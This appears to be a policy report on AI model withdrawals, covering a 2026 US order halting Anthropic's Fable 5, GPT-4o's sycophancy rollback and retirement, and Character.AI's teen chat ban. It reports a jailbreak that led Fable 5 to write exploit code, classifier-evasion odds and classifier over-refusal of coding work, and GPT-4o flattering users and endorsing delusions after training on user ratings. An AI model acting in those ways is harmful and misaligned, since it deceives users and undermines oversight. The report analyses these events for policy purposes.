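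Lost AI answers can explain only part of the slowdown, unless the detection software missed most of them. It flagged 3.6% of the study's 230,000 answers as AI-written, far too few to have supplied a fifth of the quick solutions unless they were unusually fast and successful. People may also have asked harder questions once they expected a human reply, or contributors may have taken more care. In either case, slower answers weren't necessarily worse. The study does not measure how many answers were wrong, which was the moderators' main concern.

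Findings differ on how bans affect the number of questions. Wang and Zheng (2024), whose work Ma and colleagues discuss, found that both questions and answers declined after bans, but they studied mostly programming sites. Ma and colleagues found no clear change on science and technology sites, so the increase they found on other sites may not apply to programming.

The ban was easy to evade, but use of ChatGPT seems to have fallen anyway. Before the bans, detection software flagged about the same share of answers as AI-written on sites that later adopted a ban as on sites that didn't. Afterwards, the flagged share dropped sharply on the sites with a ban and rose slightly on the others. Regular contributors build up a public reputation under one account, so even a modest chance of suspension may have deterred them. But contributors could have rewritten ChatGPT's text until it no longer looked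 like AI, in which case the flagged share fell by more than actual use did. The software was designed to recognise text from ChatGPT and its predecessors, so the result is weak evidence of whether moderators could enforce such a rule against newer models.

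## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline for everybody, three days after releasing them. American officials feared that the models would help people break into computer systems, whereas Italy had blocked ChatGPT over personal data. The halt lasted 19 days for most users, and evading it was almost impossible. The halt seems to have harmed programmers little, but there is no public evidence that it prevented an attack, and it gave other countries a reason to distrust American suppliers.

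### Three days on the market

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. This ability can help defenders repair their systems and attackers break into them. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against hacking requests.

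Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past those safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials around the same time, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

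| Date (Eastern Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the jailbreak |
| 12 June, 1:00 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, by an Anthropic source's account |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the export-control order |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access |
| 26 June | The government lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 |
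| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. American export rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered immigrants in American offices and Anthropic's own foreign staff. American citizens could still lawfully use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality at short notice, so it blocked access for everyone.

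Lutnick wrote that the licence requirement would apply "until further notice" and did not explain why it was necessary, according to Bloomberg's report in News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The order therefore had no end date or restart condition. Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily to find out what would satisfy them.

On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). He kept the controls on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list of approved users at any time (Axios, 2026, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*). When he lifted the controls four days later, Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including foreign ones.

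### What the jailbreak exposed

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then gave the same tasks to less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tested could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest.

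If these results are right, an attacker who knew Amazon's technique lost nothing when Fable 5 was withdrawn, because the same help was available elsewhere. But the test covers only what Amazon's researchers extracted, so it can't show whether a different prompt would have reached the abilities that distinguish Mythos 5 from other models.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, also read Amazon's report. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask, and that the government's response was out of proportion to the findings. Her opinion is useful because she doesn't work for Anthropic, although Anthropic gave her the report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. The letter shows how unpopular the order was among specialists, but it includes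 no new test of the model.

Anthropic is the only source for several important claims, including the comparison with weaker models, the success rate of its later fix, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) consider its safeguards "extraordinarily strong". The government's decision to lift the controls is consistent with that account, but CAISI's own findings do not appear to be public. The dates and terms of the order are better supported, because reporters saw copies of Lutnick's letters.

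### The government's case

Officials say the order was a last resort. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that other officials told Politico they had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate. Anthropic's side says the first warning came with the 90-minute deadline. By that account, the deadline expired at 2:30 pm, almost three hours before the order arrived, so Anthropic had more than 90 minutes to comply voluntarily.

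Amazon's role gives the government's concern some credibility, because Amazon had at least $13 billion invested in Anthropic and little obvious reason to exaggerate. But Jassy also told Bessent that the hacking abilities of every leading model worried him, so his warning supports a rule for the whole industry better than an order against one company.

Officials also worried about access by China. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the White House suspected that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. The claim comes from one unnamed person, and it is unclear which group this was, how it got access or how the White House found out. Anthropic says officials never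 mentioned the matter in their talks about the jailbreak.

Relations between the government and Anthropic had already worsened over who could use Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic says the developer ended a telecoms company's access when the government asked. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's report may therefore have triggered an order that some officials already wanted.

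The two worries need different remedies, because better safeguards on Fable 5 can stop a jailbreak but can't stop a trusted partner from leaking access to Mythos 5. Officials returned Mythos 5, the less protected model, to vetted American organisations before they restored public access to Fable 5. This suggests they cared a lot about who was using the models, as well as what the safeguards would block.

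At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, denied that a phone call had prompted the order. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the government had made its own assessment of the risks and pointed to CAISI as the body that does such work. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), members of Congress had already asked for the factual basis and technical evaluation behind the order. Both the government and Anthropic appeal to CAISI's judgement, but outsiders can't check what it was.

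### Two ways to judge a dangerous model

According to *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026), Anthropic asked how much Fable 5 added to what attackers could already do with other tools, while officials seem to have asked whether the model had a dangerous ability at all. Nearly every leading model has some dangerous ability, so the officials' test could justify halting almost any of them. But Hoefer also points out that a government can't take back an ability once it has spread, and that waiting for proof may mean acting too late.

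This argument is weaker for a model that runs on its maker's servers than for one that people can download, because the maker can shut it off whenever a problem appears. But a shutdown can't undo some harms. An attacker who used the model to find a vulnerability still knows about it, and a rival that trained its own model on the stronger model's answers, a process called distillation, keeps the result. The case for halting Fable 5 at once was therefore strongest if someone was already using it in one of these ways, and there is very little public evidence that anyone was.

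Later tests give the government's view some support. In July 2026, British and American government researchers tested Kimi K3, a new open-weight model from China. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 41 tasks, whereas the best closed models averaged about 20 successes. In a simulated attack on a company network, it succeeded once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. The researchers ran the closed models with their safeguards off, so this comparison shows what a complete jailbreak might release. Although weaker models could reproduce what Amazon extracted from Fable 5, they evidently couldn't match everything a top model can do without its safeguards.

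### The new safety classifier

Anthropic responded to the order by training a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks conversations for dangerous requests and answers. If the classifier flags a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead of Fable 5, and the user gets a notice.

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A user who disguises a request slightly may therefore get past the classifier without reaching anything dangerous. In Anthropic's view, Amazon's technique worked only on requests within this margin.

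Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier will handle a new one. An attacker can also keep trying. If exactly 1% of attempts got through, each independent of the others, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within 69 tries. In practice the attacker's odds should be worse, since fewer than 1% get through and repeated attempts may draw attention to the account. Anthropic also says that any answers that get through would lack the detail an attacker needs.

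The classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than its predecessor did. Anthropic hasn't said how many more, but even a low error rate can block many harmless requests when few requests are malicious. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of every million requests are malicious, and that the classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would block 9,999 harmless requests and 99 malicious ones, a ratio of about 100 to 1.

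False alarms were already common under the old safeguards. Hua notes that on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of difficult computing tasks, about one in five of Fable 5's runs fell back to Opus 4.8 after a safety refusal. Some of the disruption from the halt therefore continued after 1 July, because the model users got back refused more of their ordinary work than before.

### What programmers lost

Hua's study gives the only careful estimate of how much the halt harmed users. It uses public records from GitHub, where programmers submit proposed changes to a project's code as "pull requests", which someone then merges or rejects. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, can add a line to each pull request naming the model that helped write it. Hua used these lines to see who was using Fable 5 and when.

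Hua followed 297 developers who used Fable 5 in its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never named Fable 5. Almost all the Fable 5 users obeyed the halt because they had no choice. Fable 5's share of their Claude pull requests fell from 82.3% to 0.9%, and 74.6% named Opus 4.8 during the suspension. The remaining 0.9% may be code that developers wrote before the halt and submitted later.

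The main measure is the merge rate, the share of pull requests merged within seven days. Hua averaged the rate over the two periods when Fable 5 was available and subtracted the rate during the suspension, in a difference-in-differences comparison with the other group:

*Effect of access = ½ × (rate before the halt + rate after it) − rate during the halt*

By this calculation, access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3, so the true effect could be zero, a small loss or a modest gain. Developers with access didn't use Fable 5 for everything, so Hua also estimated the effect on each pull request that did use it. That estimate was 2.7 points, again with an interval that included zero. Developers opened about as many pull requests during the suspension (5.0 per day) as before Fable 5's release (4.8 per day).

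Before the release, however, these developers already merged 92.7% of their pull requests within a week, so the merge rate could rise by at most 7.3 points. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests from the study, developers merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore shows that the developer thought the work was finished. If Fable 5 wrote better code or saved its users an hour of checking, the merge rate would probably not reflect it.

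Hua also tested the share of pull requests merged within one hour, which had more room to rise because it started at about 74%. The estimated effect was zero, give or take 5.8 percentage points. In a second test, five ordinary upgrades to newer Claude models in 2026 brought no clear improvement in the merge rate. Together these results make it unlikely that losing Fable 5 for 19 days held up much routine programming.

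The share of the group's Claude pull requests that named Fable 5 fell from 82.3% before the halt to 26.9% after it. The drop exaggerates the change, since many people had been trying out a model released that week. Anthropic also limited subscribers to using Fable 5 for half of their weekly allowance until 7 July and then charged for it separately, and the new classifier was sending some coding requests to Opus 4.8. Users may also have discovered that they didn't need Fable 5, and lost trust may have played a part, but this figure isn't enough to separate either explanation from the effect of the price.

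### What attacks did it prevent?

Hua's figures measure only what lawful users lost, so they can't show whether the halt prevented any harm or was worth the disruption. To find out whether it reduced harm, researchers would have to estimate how many attacks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have assisted in those 19 days, then subtract those that attackers could carry out anyway with other models. Nobody has published such an estimate.

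Anthropic could supply some of the evidence. It said on the day of the order that it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. It could have searched the data from the first three days for people using Amazon's technique and reported how many it found. The result would show whether there was any misuse to interrupt. Finding none would not prove that the halt was needless, because someone might have discovered a worse jailbreak the following week.

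The halt may also have done some harm to computer security. Project Glasswing's partners were using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws in their own systems, and they lost access to it for two weeks. Institutions in about 15 countries had access through the programme, and foreign ones waited longer than American ones to get it back. An attacker who finds a flaw first can exploit it until somebody repairs it, so a delay of a few weeks could matter more than the programmers' lost output. Nobody seems to have counted the delayed repairs.

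Anthropic would probably have improved its safeguards even without a halt, since it regularly updates them and Amazon had reported the problem to it directly. But according to Sacks, Amodei refused to fix this problem until the government acted, and the new classifier did come after the order. Officials could instead have asked Anthropic to block all cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 while it worked on the fix, keeping the model available for everything else.

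### Did users move to Chinese models?

Critics warned that the order would drive customers to Chinese open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. Within days, the Chinese company Z.ai launched one called GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model that no government could take away. Z.ai's shares rose more than 30% in a day, according to *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026).

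The only directly relevant usage figures come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models from different companies. *Quantitative Analysis*, a 2026 blog post, used these figures to argue that Z.ai had taken Anthropic's customers. The table groups the post's weekly figures.

| Share of OpenRouter traffic, % | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
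| Anthropic | 19.1 | 20.7 | 17.7 | 17.6 |
| Z.ai (GLM models) | 0 | 0 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax, Tencent | 66.8 | 67.6 | 62.5 | 59.1 |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9 | 11.6 | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| Others | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 4.8 |

Anthropic's share fell and Z.ai's rose, but the four other Chinese companies lost more than Z.ai gained. The combined share of all five fell from 67.6% in the week of the order to 65.8% two weeks later. Even if every company in the last row were Chinese, the total Chinese share would have risen by only about three points. Z.ai seems to have taken most of its new traffic from its Chinese rivals.

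The timing also suggests that developers didn't rush from Fable 5 to Z.ai. On Monday 15 June, the first working day without Fable 5, they sent about 50 billion tokens (chunks of text) to Z.ai's older model, compared with 63 billion on an average day earlier that month. Traffic jumped to 262 billion tokens the next day, when GLM-5.2 reached OpenRouter. A popular new model at a low price would have attracted users with or without the order. Z.ai almost certainly didn't build GLM-5.2 in response to the order, since it would have had only three days to do so, but the order did give the company very good publicity.

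Anthropic's decline was also smaller than it looks. OpenRouter's total traffic grew by about a third in June, from 24 trillion tokens a week to 32 trillion. Anthropic handled about 5.6 trillion in the last week of June, down from 6 trillion in the week of Fable 5's release but up from 4.6 trillion the week before the release. Its share fell as total traffic grew, and part of the loss was the end of a surge of interest in a new product.

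All of these figures are rough. For example, the zeros for Z.ai cannot be right, because 63 billion tokens a day is nearly 2% of the traffic in early June. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily, and the data leave out people who use Claude through Anthropic's own apps. Measuring by tokens also favours cheap models. Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens and DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48, so a developer who moved the same budget from Fable 5 to V4 Pro would generate 14 times as much traffic.

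Chinese models were already popular before the order, having grown from under 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 to a majority in 2026 (Graylin and Rosenwasser, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, 2026). Hua's data, which follow individual people, suggest that most displaced Fable 5 users moved to Anthropic's Opus 4.8. But Hua identified models by Claude Code's labels, so work done entirely with a Chinese model would not be counted. The order plausibly nudged some customers towards Chinese models, but there is little evidence yet that it moved many.

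### Trust in American suppliers

Politicians abroad reacted within days. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said other people can unplug infrastructure they control, and the French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau called the order a "wake-up call". Al Carns, a British MP, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. Nolan reports that the episode strengthened calls for "sovereign AI", meaning models and computing power that a country controls itself. In South Korea, the founder of the AI company Upstage called for the country to become as self-reliant as possible, while Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI, another American company.

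Many critics of the order think the damage will last. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that it taught foreign governments and businesses to see dependence on American AI as a risk in itself. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, says officials overstated the threat and made the country look like an unreliable supplier. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* compares American control over leading models to Iran's hold on the Strait of Hormuz, a chokepoint it can close at will.

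Most of this evidence is what people said in the first few weeks, and some of them had wanted national AI industries long before June. Leaving American suppliers is also difficult. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that few countries can afford to train leading models of their own, and advise the rest to negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models in reserve. A government that follows this advice would keep buying American AI while preparing to lose it, so the loss of credibility may not show up in sales for years. South Korea's short-selling ban left foreign investors with a similar worry.

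Relaxing the order did little to ease the worry, because Lutnick kept the power to change its terms. A customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its legal authority, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

The order may have given the government more leverage over AI companies. Kessler told Congress that developers now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its future models, faster warnings about jailbreaks and computing power for government testing. It has also begun drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. But Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, warned that companies may tell the government less if they fear that disclosing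 a problem will lead to a shutdown. Amazon's report to officials led to a shutdown within about a day, which gives other companies that find jailbreaks some reason not to report them.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day the government partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners instead of the public. OpenAI had shown the models to officials beforehand, and the officials had asked for the limited release. OpenAI objected to making this the normal procedure because it "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

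Legally this was a request, and an executive order of 2 June had set up only a voluntary process for reviewing new models. But OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor to withdraw its best product, so it had good reason to agree. After the Fable order, an administration official had told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the government first. The delay suggests that officials meant this to apply to Anthropic's competitors too, which is some evidence against the suspicion that they were simply punishing Anthropic for an earlier dispute with the Pentagon.

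The Commerce Department approved the wider release after further testing, and OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, according to Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*. The delay lasted 13 days, almost as long as the Fable halt, but was far less disruptive because the public had not yet built any work around GPT-5.6 and could keep using GPT-5.5.

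## When companies withdraw AI models that people depend on

Companies also withdraw AI models without a government order. OpenAI reversed a faulty update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025. It removed GPT-4o that August, brought it back for paying users after protests, and retired it in February 2026. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025. Decent evidence shows that such withdrawals distress some users, but hardly any shows whether they reduced harm.

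### The flattering update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished releasing on Friday 25 April made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users reported that it also supported delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

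The fault probably came from how OpenAI rewarded the model in training. The model writes answers, OpenAI scores them on several measures, and the model learns to write more answers like those that scored well. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks this score and other changes weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

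The checks before release had a similar weakness. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, as people being flattered would be expected to. No test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favourable results and released the update.

By Sunday, user feedback and internal data had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it first, according to a post by chief executive Sam Altman quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. The episode lasted less than a week, but ChatGPT had 500 million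 weekly users at the time (OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

Automated monitoring can catch some faults without waiting for complaints. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in June 2025 the company reversed an update to another model, o4-mini, within a week because its monitoring tools had detected a rise in flagged content. Those tools might not have detected flattery, since a flattering answer can contain nothing forbidden.

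The rollback almost certainly made ChatGPT less sycophantic, because it removed the update that had caused the problem. OpenAI published no count of dangerous conversations before and after the rollback, so we don't know how much harm it prevented. The restored version had faults too. OpenAI admitted that summer that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*).

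### GPT-4o goes, returns and goes again

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, users lost GPT-4o without notice as soon as their accounts received the new model. Their old conversations reopened in GPT-5. OpenAI made the change partly to simplify a confusing menu of models. By noon the next day in California, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers. On 12 August he said that it was available to all paying users by default and that OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" before removing it again.

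In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied the protest through 1,482 English-language X posts with the hashtag #Keep4o. About 13% described practical dependence, such as a business built around GPT-4o's writing, and about 27% described emotional attachment. Both figures include the 6.3% that described both, so roughly a third of the posts expressed at least one.

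These shares don't measure how many ChatGPT users depended on GPT-4o. The posts came from only 381 accounts, averaging nearly four posts each, and people who didn't mind the change had little reason to use the hashtag. Some posters may also have exaggerated their grief to get the model back.

Lai also found that posts complaining about a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to demand rights or a say in the decision (27.7% against 14.9%), but not clearly more likely to express grief. This suggests that OpenAI might have avoided some of the anger by leaving GPT-4o in the menu, though angry people may just be more likely to make both complaints and demands.

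A more capable model was a poor substitute for some users in the Reddit community studied in *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Karny and colleagues, 2025). One wrote that a companion called Rui could not exist without GPT-4o. Others tried to recreate their companions in GPT-5 by giving it detailed instructions, with mixed success.

OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement on 29 January 2026, 15 days in advance. OpenAI (2026) said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that newer models now offered warmer and more adjustable personalities. Even 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people, since ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025. The share was low partly because OpenAI had restored the model only for subscribers. Business and education customers kept GPT-4o inside their customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring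 GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

Fifteen days was less notice than OpenAI gave users in May 2026, when it allowed 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3.

Both removals may have affected safety, although OpenAI did not present either as a safety measure. If GPT-4o encouraged dependency, bringing it back for subscribers restored the risk to the people most attached to it. But some of those people said it eased their anxiety or depression, and losing it suddenly could have hurt them. Willison credits Casey Fiesler, a professor, with raising this dilemma. Nobody seems to have followed individual users to see whether they were better or worse off afterwards.

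### Character.AI and teenagers

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children. One lawsuit concerned a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of intensive conversations with one of the company's chatbots. Until the ban took effect, under-18s could chat for up to two hours a day at first, and that limit would gradually fall, Fortune (2025) reported. The company offered them videos and interactive stories in place of open-ended chat.

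The change affected about 2 million of Character.AI's 20 million users. Better content filters would not have resolved all the company's concerns. In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), it said regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly".

Some teenagers took the news badly. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) calls the ban much needed but reports that several users described it as "absolute hell". Others were relieved. One self-described teenager, quoted in *Character.AI will offer interactive ‘Stories’ to kids instead of open-ended chat*, was angry but also happy that "my addiction might be over finally". Some users want help to stop, which is a reason not to count all lost use as a lost benefit.

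There is no good public evidence that teenagers became safer after Character.AI banned minors from chatting with its AI characters. To find out, researchers would need to know how many gave up chatbots, how many moved to other ones and how many passed as adults. Teenagers who moved to a chatbot with weaker safeguards could be worse off. Character.AI estimates age partly from the kinds of characters a user talks to (The Verge's *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*), so it will probably misjudge some people. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported both questions about the age checks and praise for the ban from child-safety advocates.

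### How much distress do withdrawals cause?

The broadest evidence comes from *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which identifies 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company changed or ended an AI companion that people were using. Half were related to safety, regulation or rules set by others, such as app stores.

For 19 of these disruptions, Do and colleagues analysed about 7.1 million posts and comments in Reddit communities devoted to the products. The data ran from 90 days before each disruption to 14 days after. Software classified each post by whether it expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts. Communities about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa helped to account for unrelated changes in mood. In simplified form, the model for each day was:

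*Expected distress = usual level + existing trend + background changes + jump at the disruption + change in trend since then*

The table shows the estimated jumps as changes in odds. The last two columns compare disruptions that had the feature with those that didn't.

| Posts expressing | Average disruption | Extra jump if the change cut off part of the relationship | Extra jump if the company gave no practical help |
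|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +10.1% | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Stress | +5.8% | +12.3% | No clear difference |
| Suicidal thoughts | +11.5% | +45.6% | No clear difference |
| Loneliness | No clear change | +35.2% | +49.2% |
| Depression | No clear change | +9.7% | +7.7% |

If 2% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts beforehand, an 11.5% rise in the odds would take the share to about 2.2%. Even a small rise matters for something so serious, but this estimate is uncertain because its 95% interval includes no change. The estimated effect of practical help on loneliness is also imprecise, with an interval from about 7% to 108%.

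Keeping an AI companion online does not necessarily prevent distress, because a company can cut off part of a relationship by limiting what people can discuss with the companion, as well as by removing a model. Replika removed erotic role-play from its companions in 2023, and *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found that users' posts afterwards showed mourning and worse mental health.

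The Reddit figures probably overstate the average effect of a product change. Do and colleagues included a change only if there was a documented negative reaction to it, unless users lost access completely. Upset people may also post more than contented users after a disruption, which would raise the share of distressed posts even if nobody's health had worsened. And the software may have trouble telling grief over a companion's "death" from a person's own suicidal thoughts. The study is still good evidence that withdrawals upset these communities, though their members are probably more attached to AI companions than most users are.

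### Working without any language model

Practical dependence on a model causes less difficulty when another model can take over, as it could for most programmers during the Fable 5 suspension. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* examines what happens when no language model is available. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked frequent users in South Korea to spend four working days without language models, and analysed the diaries and interviews of ten.

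The participants found searching the web tiresome, underestimated how long tasks would take and settled for rougher writing. Some put work off until the study ended. But they also understood their work better and felt it was more their own. Some asked colleagues for help and found them more useful than a chatbot.

Ten volunteers, mostly students, can't represent the workforce, and the study did not measure how much they produced. They also knew when they would get their tools back, so postponing work made sense. In a halt with no end date, people would have to learn to do the postponed tasks themselves or drop them.

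### What notice, replacements and gradual limits changed

| | April 2025 update | GPT-4o, August 2025 | GPT-4o, February 2026 | Character.AI under-18 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main stated reason | Sycophancy | Simpler choice of models | Low use | Teenagers' safety |
| Notice | None | None | 15 days | 27 days |
| Replacement | Previous version | GPT-5 | Newer, more adjustable models | Videos and stories |
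| Gradual steps | Prompt fix before full rollback | None | Later date for some organisations | Falling daily limit |

The best direct evidence that advance notice helps comes from an experiment by Kim and colleagues, described by Do and colleagues. People who were warned before an AI interaction ended felt less loss than people whose interaction stopped suddenly, especially if they were strongly attached. The Reddit data are less clear. Poor communication made no detectable difference to the initial jump in distress, but expressions of depression rose faster afterward. The companion app Soulmate gave about a week's notice of its closure but no help with the transition, and such a warning leaves users little to do except wait.

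Companies that withdraw a model can help users by letting them export conversations, giving them temporary access to the old model, or offering a way to move a companion elsewhere. Inflection, for example, let users of its chatbot Pi export their conversations. This help probably reduces loneliness, but the companies that offered it may also have handled the rest of the change better, which would make its effect hard to isolate.

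Temporary access may make it harder for users to accept losing a model. Poonsiriwong and colleagues read about 800 posts closely and found that people who thought a loss was reversible often tried repeatedly to undo it, while those who saw it as final tended to accept it. When Altman restored GPT-4o, he said that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to keep it. An end date might have helped users move on, though people who have already accepted a loss may be more willing to call it final.

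Character.AI's two-hour cap took effect on the day of the announcement, so it cut the heaviest use immediately and gave teenagers less opportunity to rush into long final conversations. They also had almost four weeks to get used to losing open-ended chat. But if that chat was dangerous for some of them, phasing it out also prolonged their exposure. No comparison shows whether an overnight ban would have caused less harm.

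Giving two weeks' notice of the April rollback would have been a mistake, because a model that endorsed delusions would have kept running in the meantime. Few people could have grown attached to a version only days old, and OpenAI had a replacement ready. The choice is harder when a dangerous model has been in use for a year and people rely on it. The company may have to stop it at once, but it can still let users read and export their old conversations, tell them whether the model is coming back, and direct anyone in distress to human help. It can prepare all of this before it knows which model it will have to withdraw.

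## Ordering an AI halt: authority, evidence and scope

Governments have few laws written for stopping an AI system that people already use. Some can use powers made for other purposes, as the United States did with export controls against Claude Fable 5. When an official should use such a power depends on how likely the danger is, how much of it a halt would remove and what losses the halt would cause.

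### Who can order a stop today

| Power or proposal | What the authority could do | Trigger | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The Commission's judgement | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | National authorities can order a fix, withdrawal or recall | Risk to health, safety or rights | Applies since 2 August 2026, but companies' own duties may start later |
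| South Korea | Any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown | Imminent harm to life or body | In force |
| Vietnam | Authorities can require suspension or recall | Serious incident | In force since 1 March 2026 |
| US export controls | Commerce Department can require a licence for foreign access | National security | Used on 12 June 2026, lifted on 30 June |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown | An incident that has already happened | Bill in committee |
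| Anthropic's draft bill | Government could block a model if a court agreed | Imminent, very large harm | Draft, which Anthropic has said it will revise |

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A company that disobeys the Commission over a general-purpose model can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

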